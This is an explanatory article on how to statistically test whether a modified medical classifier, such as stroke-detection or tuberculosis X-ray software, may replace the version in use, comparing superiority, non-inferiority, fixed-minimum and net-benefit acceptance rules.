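# Superiority and non-inferiority testing of a modified medical classifier on several performance endpoints

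## What is tested when a medical classifier changes

A medical classifier is software that uses a scan, a blood sample or a health record to sort patients by whether they probably have a condition. Developers often change such software, and before a new version replaces the one in use, someone has to decide from test data whether it is good enough. Two kinds of statistical test, both familiar from drug trials, can help with that decision. A superiority test is used to show that the new version is better, and a non-inferiority test is used to show that any loss in performance is smaller than a limit fixed beforehand. The decision is hard mainly because a classifier has several measures of performance, and a change can improve one while worsening another.

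Viz.ai's ContaCT, for example, analyses CT angiograms (scans of the brain's blood vessels) and notifies a specialist when it detects a suspected large vessel occlusion, a blockage that can cause a severe stroke. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in February 2018. The FDA's decision summary, available through *ContaCT* in Innolitics' online database of device clearances, describes a test on 300 scans from two American sites. Neuroradiologists decided by majority which scans contained an occlusion, and about half did. ContaCT flagged 87.8% of the scans with an occlusion and correctly left 89.6% of those without one unflagged.

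Suppose that Viz.ai retrains the model and wants to replace the version in use (the incumbent) with the modified one (the candidate). *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) considers this case and gives the two figures as 87% and 89%. The company might train on more images, extract different image features or add clinical data from health records. The case is hypothetical as far as the public record shows. The algorithm stayed the same when the product became Viz LVO, according to the 2022 clearance in Innolitics' *Viz LVO ContaCT*. Under the rules described in FDA's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, retraining on new data would generally require another FDA review, but a maker can now obtain advance authorisation for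 listed changes through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

### Why a retrained model can be worse

Retraining a classifier on more data usually improves it. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model retrained every six months had an accuracy of 85.9% over six simulated years, compared with 83.0% for a model that was never retrained. Retraining every three months gave no further improvement.

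But it can go wrong in several ways. Feng and colleagues point out that a maker may simplify a model to make it cheaper or easier to interpret, and lose accuracy as a result. Developers who repeatedly tune a model on the same training data may fit its quirks, and even a properly trained model will perform worse than expected if later patients differ from those in its training data. Extra data can also make a model worse. *When More is Less* (2023), a study of chest X-ray models, traces some losses to spurious correlations that arise when developers pool data from different hospitals. For instance, if one hospital's data include far more sick patients than another's, a model can do well in training by recognising the hospital. A model in use also affects how doctors treat patients, and so affects the records from which the next version learns. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*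 (2025) describes an experiment on hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the rate of false alarms while a common summary of performance looked stable.

Adding data to a classifier can improve it overall while making it miss more patients in one group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) added laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission to hospital. They compared it with a model retrained on the old inputs alone, using 78,475 visits, and had each model flag the fifth of patients at highest predicted risk. The model with laboratory results flagged more of the admitted patients overall. Among admitted patients who had not yet had laboratory tests, however, it flagged 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model, because patients with test results had moved up the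 ranking and displaced them. The same pattern appeared at a second hospital, where the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a classifier gets right, does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms, which have quite different consequences with ContaCT. If ContaCT misses an occlusion, it sends no notification and the patient waits for the ordinary route, which can be slow. In the 44 correctly flagged cases with recorded times, ContaCT notified the specialist after about 7 minutes on average, compared with about 59 minutes through the ordinary route. If ContaCT raises a false alarm, a specialist looks at the images and dismisses them.

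Two measures keep these mistakes apart. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier calls positive, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it calls negative:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Each is an endpoint, meaning a performance measure on which the decision depends. Feng and colleagues note that these are the most common endpoints for classifiers with a yes-or-no output because they tend not to depend on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the condition. Accuracy does depend on it:

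accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

When a condition is rare, specificity dominates that sum. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, of whom 10.3% tested positive for tuberculosis. A program that called everybody healthy would have been 89.7% accurate on this group while missing every case. The older version, at a setting that caught 90% of the cases, classified only half of the people correctly.

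That setting is the decision threshold. Most classifiers first compute a score, then return a positive result if the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. ContaCT's area was 0.91.

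The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients, but clinics act on scores above a chosen threshold. In the Vietnamese comparison, the newer version had the larger area, 0.78 against 0.76, but it also gave higher scores overall. At the old threshold, sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4% and specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, which meant 17 more cases found and 553 more false alarms. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, found the same problem in rural South Africa with three successive versions of another tuberculosis program. The areas were nearly equal (0.78, 0.79 and 0.80), but at a threshold of 40 sensitivity was 79.8%, then 88.9%, then 66.7%, so a clinic that installed the last update and kept that threshold would have missed a third of the cases.

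The test therefore covers a model together with its threshold, and a new threshold is as much a modification as new training data. More than two endpoints may also be needed. Feng and colleagues suggest also measuring performance in subgroups, to guarantee each a minimum level of accuracy. The emergency patients without laboratory tests illustrate the need for this.

### Testing both versions on the same patients

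The cleanest way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same patients, which is called paired testing. This is easy with software, since a stored scan can go through both versions, and it ensures that neither version is tested on harder cases than the other.

Pairing also reveals changes that totals hide. After Codlin and colleagues adjusted the newer version's threshold, both versions found 253 of the 280 people with tuberculosis, but the totals don't show whether these were the same 253 people. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Many negative flips can occur even when average performance improves. A patient whom only one version, old or new, classifies correctly is a discordant pair.

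Only the discordant pairs affect the estimated difference. Let *n* be the number of patients with the condition, *b* the number whom only the candidate catches and *c* the number whom only the incumbent catches. The estimated change in sensitivity is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is roughly

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose a test set has 150 scans with an occlusion, about as many as in the ContaCT study. The incumbent detects 132 and the candidate 135, including nine that only the candidate detects and six that only the incumbent detects. Sensitivity rises from 88% to 90%, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 150 such scans, with the same sensitivities, the standard error would have been about 3.6 points.

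### Two thresholds for one confidence bound

A rise of 2 points on 150 scans could easily be luck. A statistical test deals with this by starting from a null hypothesis, a statement that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. For a change of classifier the null hypothesis is the unwelcome possibility, and the maker has to overturn it. Write Δ for the candidate's true sensitivity minus the incumbent's, and ε for the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the people running the study will tolerate. The two null hypotheses are then:

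- superiority: Δ ≤ 0, the candidate is no better than the incumbent;
- non-inferiority: Δ ≤ −ε, the candidate is worse by at least the margin.

Two probabilities describe how well a statistical test works. The one-sided error rate is the largest chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which here means passing a candidate that should have failed. It is called one-sided because it counts only mistakes in the candidate's favour. Planners commonly set it at 2.5%. Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when the candidate is as good as the planners assumed, and it grows with the number of patients.

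In practice, both tests use one number, the lower confidence bound for Δ. This bound is a cautious estimate of Δ, calculated by a method that puts it above the true value in no more than, say, 2.5% of studies. At that level, it is also the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval. If the bound is above zero, the candidate has shown superiority; if it is above −ε, the candidate has shown non-inferiority. Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025), in *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, recommend using confidence intervals for tests in this way because intervals are more informative. Their recommendation concerns a single new diagnostic test whose sensitivity and specificity must each exceed a fixed minimum, much as ContaCT had to meet preset goals in 2018. The same logic applies to a replacement, with the difference between versions in place of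 the sensitivity itself.

In the worked example the lower bound is 2 − 1.96 × 2.6, or about −3.1 points. Feng and colleagues use a margin of 5 points in their simulations, and by that standard the candidate is non-inferior, though it has not shown superiority. With separate sets of scans the bound would have been about −5.1, and the same candidate would have failed. Other results are possible, of course:

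| 95% interval for the change in sensitivity, in points | Superior? | Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +7 | yes | yes |
| −3.1 to +7.1 | not shown | yes |
| −4 to −1 | no | yes |
| −8 to +4 | not shown | not shown |

The interval from −4 to −1 lies entirely below zero, so the candidate is almost certainly worse. It still passes the non-inferiority test because the loss is smaller than the agreed limit. "Non-inferior" here means "not unacceptably worse", so the name is slightly misleading.

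### Why "no significant difference" does not show non-inferiority

A non-significant result from an ordinary test for a difference does not show that two versions of a classifier are equivalent. The test assumes no difference, so the maker does not have to prove equivalence, and a study can fail to overturn the assumption simply because it is small. Suppose that, of 20 patients with the condition, the incumbent catches 18 and the candidate catches 15, missing five that the incumbent caught and catching two that it missed. Sensitivity has dropped by 15 percentage points, but an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.45, far from significant. If such a result counted as equivalence, a maker could get a bad update through more easily by testing it on fewer patients. The same maker would fail a non-inferiority test, because a small study gives a wide confidence interval whose lower bound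 falls below the allowed margin.

The mistake is easy to find in current work. In *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained a model that predicts an antibiotic's side effects and compared the outputs of the two versions. They took a p-value above 0.05 to mean that there was no significant difference and that the original model was still adequate. Their validation groups had 380 and 114 patients, and this rule makes "no difference" easier to conclude in the smaller group. The rule also compares the two versions' predictions with each other without checking whether they were correct.

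A non-significant difference can leave open whether a modified classifier performs acceptably close to the original. Codlin and colleagues report no statistical difference in specificity (p = 0.148) between the newer tuberculosis software with an adjusted threshold (43.2%) and the older version (45.8%). The newer version gave 65 more false alarms among 2,428 people without tuberculosis. If the counts are treated as though each version had read a separate group, the interval for the difference runs from about 5.5 points worse to 0.1 points better. A screening programme willing to accept a loss of up to 5 points could not rule out a larger loss from this interval. The proper paired interval may well be narrower, but calculating it requires each person's results.

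### Three questions from a blood test

Feng and colleagues illustrate the case of several endpoints at once with a device from Sight Diagnostics, which images a blood sample and estimates the values in a complete blood count. The endpoints in the company's trial were the slope and intercept of the line relating the device's estimates to the reference values. With perfect agreement, the slope is one and the intercept is zero. After authorisation, the company might want to fit a more complex model or image the blood with a different device, and either change could improve some estimates and worsen others.

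If every endpoint had to improve, a new version of ContaCT that caught many more strokes at exactly the old specificity could pass only through a statistical error.

Superiority is hard to prove on an endpoint that is already close to perfect. A specificity of 99.5% can rise by at most half a percentage point, and a study large enough to prove so small a gain may be infeasible, however much the candidate improves on other endpoints. Because of difficulties like these, Feng and colleagues combine the two kinds of test, requiring non-inferiority on every endpoint and superiority on at least one.

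The margin still has to be chosen. A 5-point margin on ContaCT's sensitivity would allow missed occlusions to rise from about 12 in every 100 to nearly 17. The same margin on specificity would allow up to five more needless notifications for every 100 patients without an occlusion. According to the FDA's summary, each needless notification takes a little of a specialist's time and does not affect the patient.

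## Choosing the rule for an acceptable change

Before anyone tests a candidate, the people responsible for the decision need an acceptance rule, which states the combinations of endpoint results that permit the change. If the two endpoints are sensitivity and specificity, each version of the classifier is a point on a graph, with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and specificity on the vertical axis. Better versions lie further up and to the right. A hypothetical incumbent much like ContaCT has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%, and the rule corresponds to the region of the graph where its replacement may lie.

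The table gives five possible rules. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the true changes in sensitivity and specificity, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the corresponding margins. The regions assume margins of 5 percentage points and, for the last rule, minimums of 80%.

| Rule | Condition | Region on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Superior everywhere | Δ₁ > 0 and Δ₂ > 0 | The rectangle above and to the right of the incumbent |
| Non-inferior everywhere | Δ₁ > −ε₁ and Δ₂ > −ε₂ | A larger rectangle with its lower left corner at 83% sensitivity and 85% specificity |
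| Non-inferior with a gain | As above, and also Δ₁ > 0 or Δ₂ > 0 | The larger rectangle with a 5-point square cut out of its lower left corner |
| Named gain (here, sensitivity) | Δ₁ > 0 and Δ₂ > −ε₂ | Everything to the right of the incumbent and above 85% specificity |
| Fixed minimums | Sensitivity > 80% and specificity > 80% | A rectangle whose corner stays at 80% and 80% wherever the incumbent lies |

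These conditions concern true performance, which can't be observed directly, so the test data have to support each inequality. The first four rules are nested. A candidate that is superior on every endpoint also passes the named-gain rule, a candidate that passes the named-gain rule also passes "non-inferior with a gain", and a candidate that passes any of these is non-inferior on every endpoint. Fixed minimums are not part of this nesting because they don't compare the candidate with the incumbent.

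### Requiring improvement on every endpoint

Requiring superiority on every endpoint is the easiest rule to defend to patients, because neither false negatives nor false positives may become more common. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) includes a hypothetical example of this rule, in which a manufacturer retrains software that highlights possible abnormalities during a shoulder ultrasound. The plan requires both sensitivity and specificity to be significantly better than before.

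The rule is also common in drug trials. A new drug for Alzheimer's disease, for example, commonly has to improve both scores on a cognitive test and a clinician's overall impression of the patient (Tamhane and Dmitrienko, 2010, *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). Tamhane and Dmitrienko add that a treatment seldom has very different effects on the endpoints of one trial. This is much less true of classifiers, because moving the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. A maker with a better model could choose a threshold that improves both a little. But a stroke service that mainly wants fewer missed occlusions would get only part of the possible benefit, and two small gains are harder to prove than one large one.

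The rule is hard to satisfy when the incumbent is close to 100% on an endpoint. For an incumbent with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the acceptance region is 20 points wide and only half a point high. Among 1,000 people without the condition, this incumbent would raise about five false alarms. A candidate that raised none would have five discordant pairs in its favour and none against. If the two versions were equally good, all five pairs would favour the candidate 3.1% of the time (one in 32), which exceeds the usual 2.5% error rate. The candidate would therefore fail on a test set of this size, however many more cases it found. If the incumbent scored exactly 100% on either endpoint, the region would be empty and no candidate could replace it. A study with many endpoints, such as sensitivity and specificity in several subgroups, is likely to have at least one near 100%.

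### Tolerating small losses

At the other extreme, a rule could require only superiority on any one endpoint. Tamhane and Dmitrienko consider this too weak for many trials. For a classifier it is useless, because a program that calls every patient positive has a sensitivity of 100%. Another of FDA's invented examples concerns software that flags X-rays showing a misplaced feeding tube, so that radiologists read them first. The short summary of the planned change includes a target for sensitivity but nothing about specificity. A full plan would also need a condition on specificity, because software that flagged every X-ray would meet the target without helping radiologists decide which to read first.

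Non-inferiority margins allow small losses but block large ones. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) apply the "non-inferior everywhere" rule to AI models in general. They divide the test data into slices, such as languages or groups of customers, and accept only models whose score on every slice falls by no more than a set tolerance. The rule only determines which models are eligible. Developers choose among these by a separate score, such as a weighted average of the changes, and keep the incumbent if the test fails.

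The incumbent always satisfies this rule, since it differs from itself by zero. The rule therefore suits changes that nobody expects to improve accuracy, such as a bug fix or a switch to a cheaper input. It also accepts a candidate that is slightly worse on every endpoint, which is a serious weakness when the candidate is a retrained model.

### Feng, Emerson and Simon's definition

Feng and colleagues deal with this weakness by requiring a gain as well. Let *f* be the incumbent, *f*′ the candidate and *m*ₖ the value of endpoint *k*. Under their Definition 1, the change from *f* to *f*′ is acceptable if

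*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − εₖ for every endpoint *k*, and

*m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one endpoint *k*.

Each value is an average over a fixed number of time periods, so one unusual month has less influence. The definition produces what Feng and colleagues call an acceptability graph, a network of all possible models with an arrow from one model to another wherever that change is acceptable.

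This definition can accept both a change and its reversal. With 5-point non-inferiority margins, a change from 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 90% and 88% is acceptable, and so is the change back. The definition therefore does not rank models from worse to better. Feng and colleagues point out that a maker could inflate its number of approvals by alternating between two such models.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the definition with a diagram in which a triangle marks the incumbent, shading marks the acceptable region, and three numbered points mark candidates. Candidate 2 is acceptable and probably lies on a better ROC curve than the incumbent, meaning one with better combinations of sensitivity and specificity across its thresholds. Candidate 1 probably lies on a better curve too, but it fails because it has lost more than the margin on one endpoint. They attribute candidate 3's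 failure to its strictly worse curve. They suggest choosing margins that encourage moves to a better curve.

The definition does not involve ROC curves, though, and it can accept a candidate with a worse one. For example, a candidate with 88.1% sensitivity and 86% specificity passes because it gains 0.1 percentage points in sensitivity and loses only 4 in specificity. Yet the incumbent could do better without a new model. If the software changed a random 4.4% of its negative results to positive, its specificity would fall to the same 86% and its sensitivity would rise to about 88.5%.

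Smaller margins would exclude some of these cases. Another remedy is to require a minimum gain. Tamhane and Dmitrienko count a treatment as superior on an endpoint only if the improvement exceeds a threshold, which is often zero but can be higher. In their illustration, the tolerated losses on two endpoints are 5 and 7 units, and the required gains are 3 and 4. Requiring a gain of 1 point would be enough to reject the candidate above. Weighing the value of the gain against the harm of the loss requires a measure such as net benefit, which neither remedy includes.

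With every margin ε set to zero, Feng and colleagues' formula requires no loss on any endpoint and a gain on at least one. This is weaker than their description of the zero-margin case, which is that a model is accepted only if it is superior on all endpoints. For example, a candidate with 94% sensitivity and exactly the incumbent's 90% specificity satisfies the formula but is not superior on specificity. Tamhane and Dmitrienko use a strict inequality for non-inferiority (Δₖ > −εₖ), so zero margins in their version do require superiority on every endpoint.

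This difference matters when a change cannot affect some endpoints. Suppose a maker replaces only the part of the software that reads children's scans, and the study measures sensitivity and specificity separately in children and adults. The adult results stay exactly the same. If the children's results improve, the formula accepts the change, while "superior on all endpoints" would reject it. If the old and new classifiers are equal on an endpoint only by coincidence, the two versions hardly differ in practice, since a candidate with truly equal specificity would almost always fail both.

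### Naming the gain or fixing a minimum

A maker who retrains a model to find more disease knows beforehand that sensitivity should improve, so the rule can require improvement on that endpoint. In an FDA example, a maker instead retrains patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction, while sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

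Naming the endpoint matters more when a study has many endpoints. In a study with ten, "non-inferior with a gain" would accept a small improvement in one subgroup alongside losses close to the margin on the other nine. The named-gain rule would accept those losses only if the model improved on the endpoint that the maker set out to improve. However, it also rejects models that improve only on a different endpoint. If a model retrained for sensitivity halves the false alarms but leaves sensitivity unchanged, it fails, and the maker cannot fairly rename the endpoint after seeing the data. "Non-inferior with a gain" therefore suits routine retraining better, where nobody knows which endpoint will benefit.

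Fixed minimums suit changes for which a comparison with the incumbent is difficult or irrelevant. One of FDA's examples is software that analyses skin lesions and was validated with a specific camera. The maker may extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a specification, provided the updated device reaches a minimum performance. In another example, a maker may speed up software that highlights possible cancers as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above preset levels.

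This rule ignores how well patients are served now. With minimums of 80%, a candidate with 81% sensitivity and 81% specificity could replace an incumbent with 88% and 90%, even though it would miss seven more of every 100 occlusions and raise nine more false alarms per 100 patients without one. The rule can also block an improvement, because a candidate with 78% sensitivity would fail even if the incumbent's was only 70%. An advantage of the rule is that the minimums stay fixed when the classifier changes, so a series of small losses cannot take performance below them.

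A manufacturer can also easily combine minimums with the other rules, as FDA's examples seem to do. When the hypothetical manufacturers test the faster cancer software and the new phones, they find performance statistically equivalent to the baseline, which is more than the stated minimums require.

### Four candidates under the five rules

The next table applies the rules to four invented candidates, again with an incumbent at 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity, margins of 5 points and minimums of 80%. It treats each candidate's performance as known exactly.

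| Candidate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Superior everywhere | Non-inferior everywhere | Non-inferior with a gain | Named gain (sensitivity) | Fixed minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retrained to find more occlusions | 94% | 87% | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: retrained to raise fewer false alarms | 86% | 95% | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C: uses a cheaper scan | 86% | 88% | no | yes | no | no | yes |
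| D: uses a simpler model | 82% | 91% | no | no | no | no | yes |

No candidate is superior on both endpoints, even though A would find half of the occlusions that the incumbent misses. B halves the false alarms but misses two more occlusions in every 100. It would have passed the named-gain rule if its maker had named specificity before the test. C is worse on both endpoints but still counts as non-inferior on both. D loses 6 percentage points of sensitivity and gains 1 of specificity, and it passes only the fixed-minimums rule.

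### Whether a change with no measured gain should pass

C is hard to judge, as is any candidate that merely equals the incumbent. One argument for rejecting such changes is that replacing a model always carries some cost and risk. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, therefore counts a tie as a "false improvement", since it brings no benefit to offset them.

Sunaryono also found that small measured gains are often illusory. In experiments on five collections of datasets and simulated tasks, a simple rule accepted every update that scored better than the current model on validation data. On separate data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the model they replaced. This share was between 38% and 64% for updates with a measured gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% for those with a gain above 2 points. A stricter rule, which required the lower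 confidence bound for the gain to exceed a set minimum, reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less.

The simple rule's failure rates are probably higher than a medical device maker would see when testing one candidate on fresh data, because each update was the best of several on the same data used to measure its gain. Still, the results support requiring a minimum gain rather than accepting any gain above zero.

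Makers may also have commercial reasons for changes that do not help patients. According to Feng and colleagues, companies have used such changes to extend patents and keep prices high, to sell more of a supposedly improved product, and to make comparison harder for competitors by constantly moving the benchmark. Software is much easier to change than a drug, so a rule that allows changes with no benefit could lead to many of them.

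Many useful changes are not meant to improve accuracy. For devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which rests on similarity to a device already on the market, FDA advises that a software change probably needs no new submission if it is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity or only returns the device to its cleared specification. Makers must still check that a security change does not affect safety or effectiveness. If they also had to show better sensitivity or specificity, devices with known flaws would stay in use longer. FDA also describes the changes suitable for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as those intended to "maintain or improve" safety or effectiveness. A cheaper or faster version may reach more patients, a benefit that neither sensitivity nor specificity measures.

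Requiring the maker to state the purpose of the change and measure it would resolve much of this disagreement. Speed and cost can both be endpoints. In FDA's cancer example, the new version processes images 20% faster. C's maker would report the saving per scan, and the people deciding could weigh it against two more missed occlusions per 100 patients with an occlusion and two more false alarms per 100 patients without one. Security patches and repairs already have a documented reason, so non-inferiority on every endpoint is a sensible standard for them. But if a maker retrains a model and cannot show an improvement of any kind, there is little reason to accept the change, since patients would risk a loss as large as the margin without any benefit.

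## When one endpoint improves and another gets worse

Lowering a classifier's decision threshold raises its sensitivity and reduces its specificity. This only moves the classifier to another point on the same ROC curve, so it separates sick people from healthy ones no better than before. Retraining or new inputs can change the curve itself, and if the new curve is higher, sensitivity may rise a lot with only a small loss of specificity. Many updates change both the curve and the threshold, so one can rarely tell from a single pair of sensitivity and specificity results which change caused them.

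The rule "non-inferior with a gain" can accept a modified classifier when only its threshold has changed. Suppose the incumbent has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the maker lowers the threshold slightly. If the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity could rise to about 88% while specificity falls to about 87%. With margins of 5 points, the loss in specificity is tolerable and the gain in sensitivity counts as an improvement.

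The gain in sensitivity is also easy to prove, because nobody who scored above the old threshold falls below the new one. Every discordant pair among people with the condition therefore favours the candidate. In a test on 1,000 people with the condition and 1,000 without, the 95% intervals for the changes would run from about +1.9 to +4.1 points for sensitivity and from −4.1 to −1.9 points for specificity. The candidate would pass even though the model itself was no better.

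The new threshold may still be better for patients. But a clinic could then get the same benefit by changing the incumbent classifier's threshold, without the risks of a new model.

### Comparing at matched specificity

To test whether the model itself is better, testers can set the candidate's threshold to match the incumbent's specificity, then compare sensitivities. In the example, matching specificity at 90% would restore the old threshold and eliminate the gain in sensitivity. Testers can also match sensitivity and compare specificity, as Codlin and colleagues did with the tuberculosis software.

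Comparing the models at matched sensitivity or specificity avoids a judgement about which error is worse, but it requires the models' underlying scores. Testers should choose the matching threshold on separate data, because a threshold tuned to the test patients also fits random variation in that group. The result holds only near the chosen operating point. If the two ROC curves cross, the model that is better at 90% specificity may be worse at 70%.

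Likelihood ratios can help when a product gives only yes-or-no results. The positive ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), should be high, and the negative ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, should be low. Biggerstaff, in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, used them to show that a test can have better predictive values than its competitor despite lower sensitivity or specificity, so that both its positive and negative results are more often right. The incumbent's ratios are 8.5 and 0.167. A candidate with 84.5% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have ratios of 16.9 and 0.163, both better despite the slightly lower sensitivity. The threshold shift gives 6.8 and 0.138, which makes negative results more reliable and positive results less reliable.

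### What the area under the curve hides

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can help distinguish a better model from a moved threshold, because moving the threshold alone doesn't change it. However, it covers all thresholds, including many that no clinic would use. In the Vietnamese comparison by Codlin and colleagues, the newer version's larger area came mostly from the part of the curve with sensitivity between 25% and 75%. Above 75%, where screening programmes normally operate, the two curves largely overlapped. The gain was also limited to people who had had tuberculosis before, among whom the area rose from 0.67 to 0.73. Among everyone else, it was 0.81 for both versions.

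The area under the ROC curve can rank versions differently from their performance at the threshold used in practice. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, found significantly larger areas for newer versions of two tuberculosis programs, one of them CAD4TB. Fehr and colleagues compared three CAD4TB versions, and the latest also had the largest area, but the difference could be due to chance. They then set each version's threshold to bring its sensitivity as close as possible to a radiologist's, which was about 81%. The specificities, from oldest to newest, were 57.4%, 62.6% and 56.6%, so the middle version did best at these thresholds.

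Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe another limitation of the area under the curve. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the area unchanged, even if no patient then reached the threshold for treatment. They still recommend reporting the area but reject the idea that any particular value makes a model useful, because the area does not reflect the harm from each kind of error.

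### Net benefit

Net benefit does take account of harm, by putting both kinds of error on one scale:

net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × *w*

The weight *w* is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. It equals the odds, *t* / (1 − *t*), at the risk threshold *t*, which is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor and patient would act. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking doctors the maximum number of biopsies they would do to find one serious prostate cancer. If the answer is ten, *t* is 10% and *w* is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies weigh as much as one cancer found.

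The risk threshold is a judgement about harms. The decision threshold, a setting in the software, matches it only if the software's score is an accurate probability and users choose the setting according to that judgement.

Now take the shift from 85% and 90% to 88% and 87%, with a risk threshold of 2%. The weight is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, which would suit a serious disease with a cheap and safe follow-up test. For every 100,000 people tested, the results are:

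| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases found | 30 | 300 |
| Extra false alarms | 2,970 | 2,700 |
| Extra false alarms, divided by 49 | 61 | 55 |
| Change in net benefit per person | −0.0003 | +0.00245 |

The unit is true positives per person tested. In a clinic with 10% prevalence, the new threshold is worth as much as finding about 245 more cases per 100,000 people with no extra false alarms. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, the same change in sensitivity and specificity does as much harm as missing about 31 more cases per 100,000.

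Vickers, Cronin and Gonen (2013), in *A simple decision analytic solution*, give a formula for the risk threshold at which the two versions break even. The odds at that threshold equal the difference in sensitivity divided by the difference in specificity, ignoring signs, multiplied by the odds of having the condition. Below the threshold, the more sensitive version is better. Here the two differences are equal, so the break-even threshold equals the prevalence. A clinic that acts at 2% risk therefore gains from the more sensitive version only if more than 2% of its patients have the condition.

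*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows the same trade-off on the ROC graph, where classifiers with equal net benefit lie on a straight line with slope *w* × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. In the example, the slope is about 2 at 1% prevalence, so sensitivity must rise by at least two points for each point of specificity lost to maintain net benefit. At 10% prevalence the slope is 0.18, so a rise of a fifth of a point is enough.

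The gain and the loss don't need to be weighed against each other if the candidate has a higher positive likelihood ratio and a lower negative likelihood ratio than the incumbent. The candidate then has a higher net benefit at every prevalence and risk threshold for which using the incumbent beats both treating everyone and treating no one.

### Separate limits or a weighted sum

Separate limits cap the loss on each endpoint however large the gain on the other, whereas net benefit is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain can offset any loss. The next table shows the results of both approaches for four invented candidates. The incumbent still has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the limits are those of "non-inferior with a gain" with 5-point margins, and the risk threshold is 2%. The last two columns give the change in net benefit per 100,000 people tested.

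| Sensitivity | Specificity | Within the limits, with a gain? | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 87% | yes | −31 | +245 |
| 95% | 84% | no | −21 | +890 |
| 82% | 95% | yes | +71 | −208 |
| 85% | 93% | yes | +61 | +55 |

The candidate with 95% sensitivity does not meet the limits because it loses 6 points of specificity, although at 10% prevalence it would do far more good than the others. The candidate with 82% sensitivity meets the limits but would do harm at that prevalence.

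An acceptance rule based on a weighted sum can allow very large losses on one endpoint. Sunaryono tested a rule based partly on net benefit, with a risk threshold of 20%, on past clinical data. Per 1,000 patients, the accepted updates found 90.9 more true positives and produced 197 more false positives, and the number of patients flagged rose from 98 to 386. At that threshold, four false positives weigh as much as one true positive, so the gain clearly outweighed the added false positives. A clinic without the staff to see four times as many flagged patients might still reject the updates. In the 2% example, replacing the incumbent with a program that calls everyone positive would even increase net benefit once prevalence exceeds about 11%. If the weight is right, the clinic should then skip the classifier and give everyone the follow-up test, but the weight may be wrong.

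People disagree about how to weigh false positives against missed cases. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps clinicians choose between conservative and more extensive surgery for ovarian tumours. Clinicians from different countries suggested risk thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations per cancer treated at the lowest threshold and 1.5 at the highest. *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care* adds that those who pay for health care may weigh these errors differently from patients and clinicians, because false positives raise costs.

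Surveying the public does not settle how to weigh sensitivity against specificity either. In the British survey experiment *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis*, people considering tests for those without symptoms would give up 1 percentage point of sensitivity to gain 1.4 points of specificity. That trade means missing one more cancer for every 139 people spared a false alarm at 1% prevalence, but for every 13 at 10% prevalence. Respondents who think in percentages may not intend either trade.

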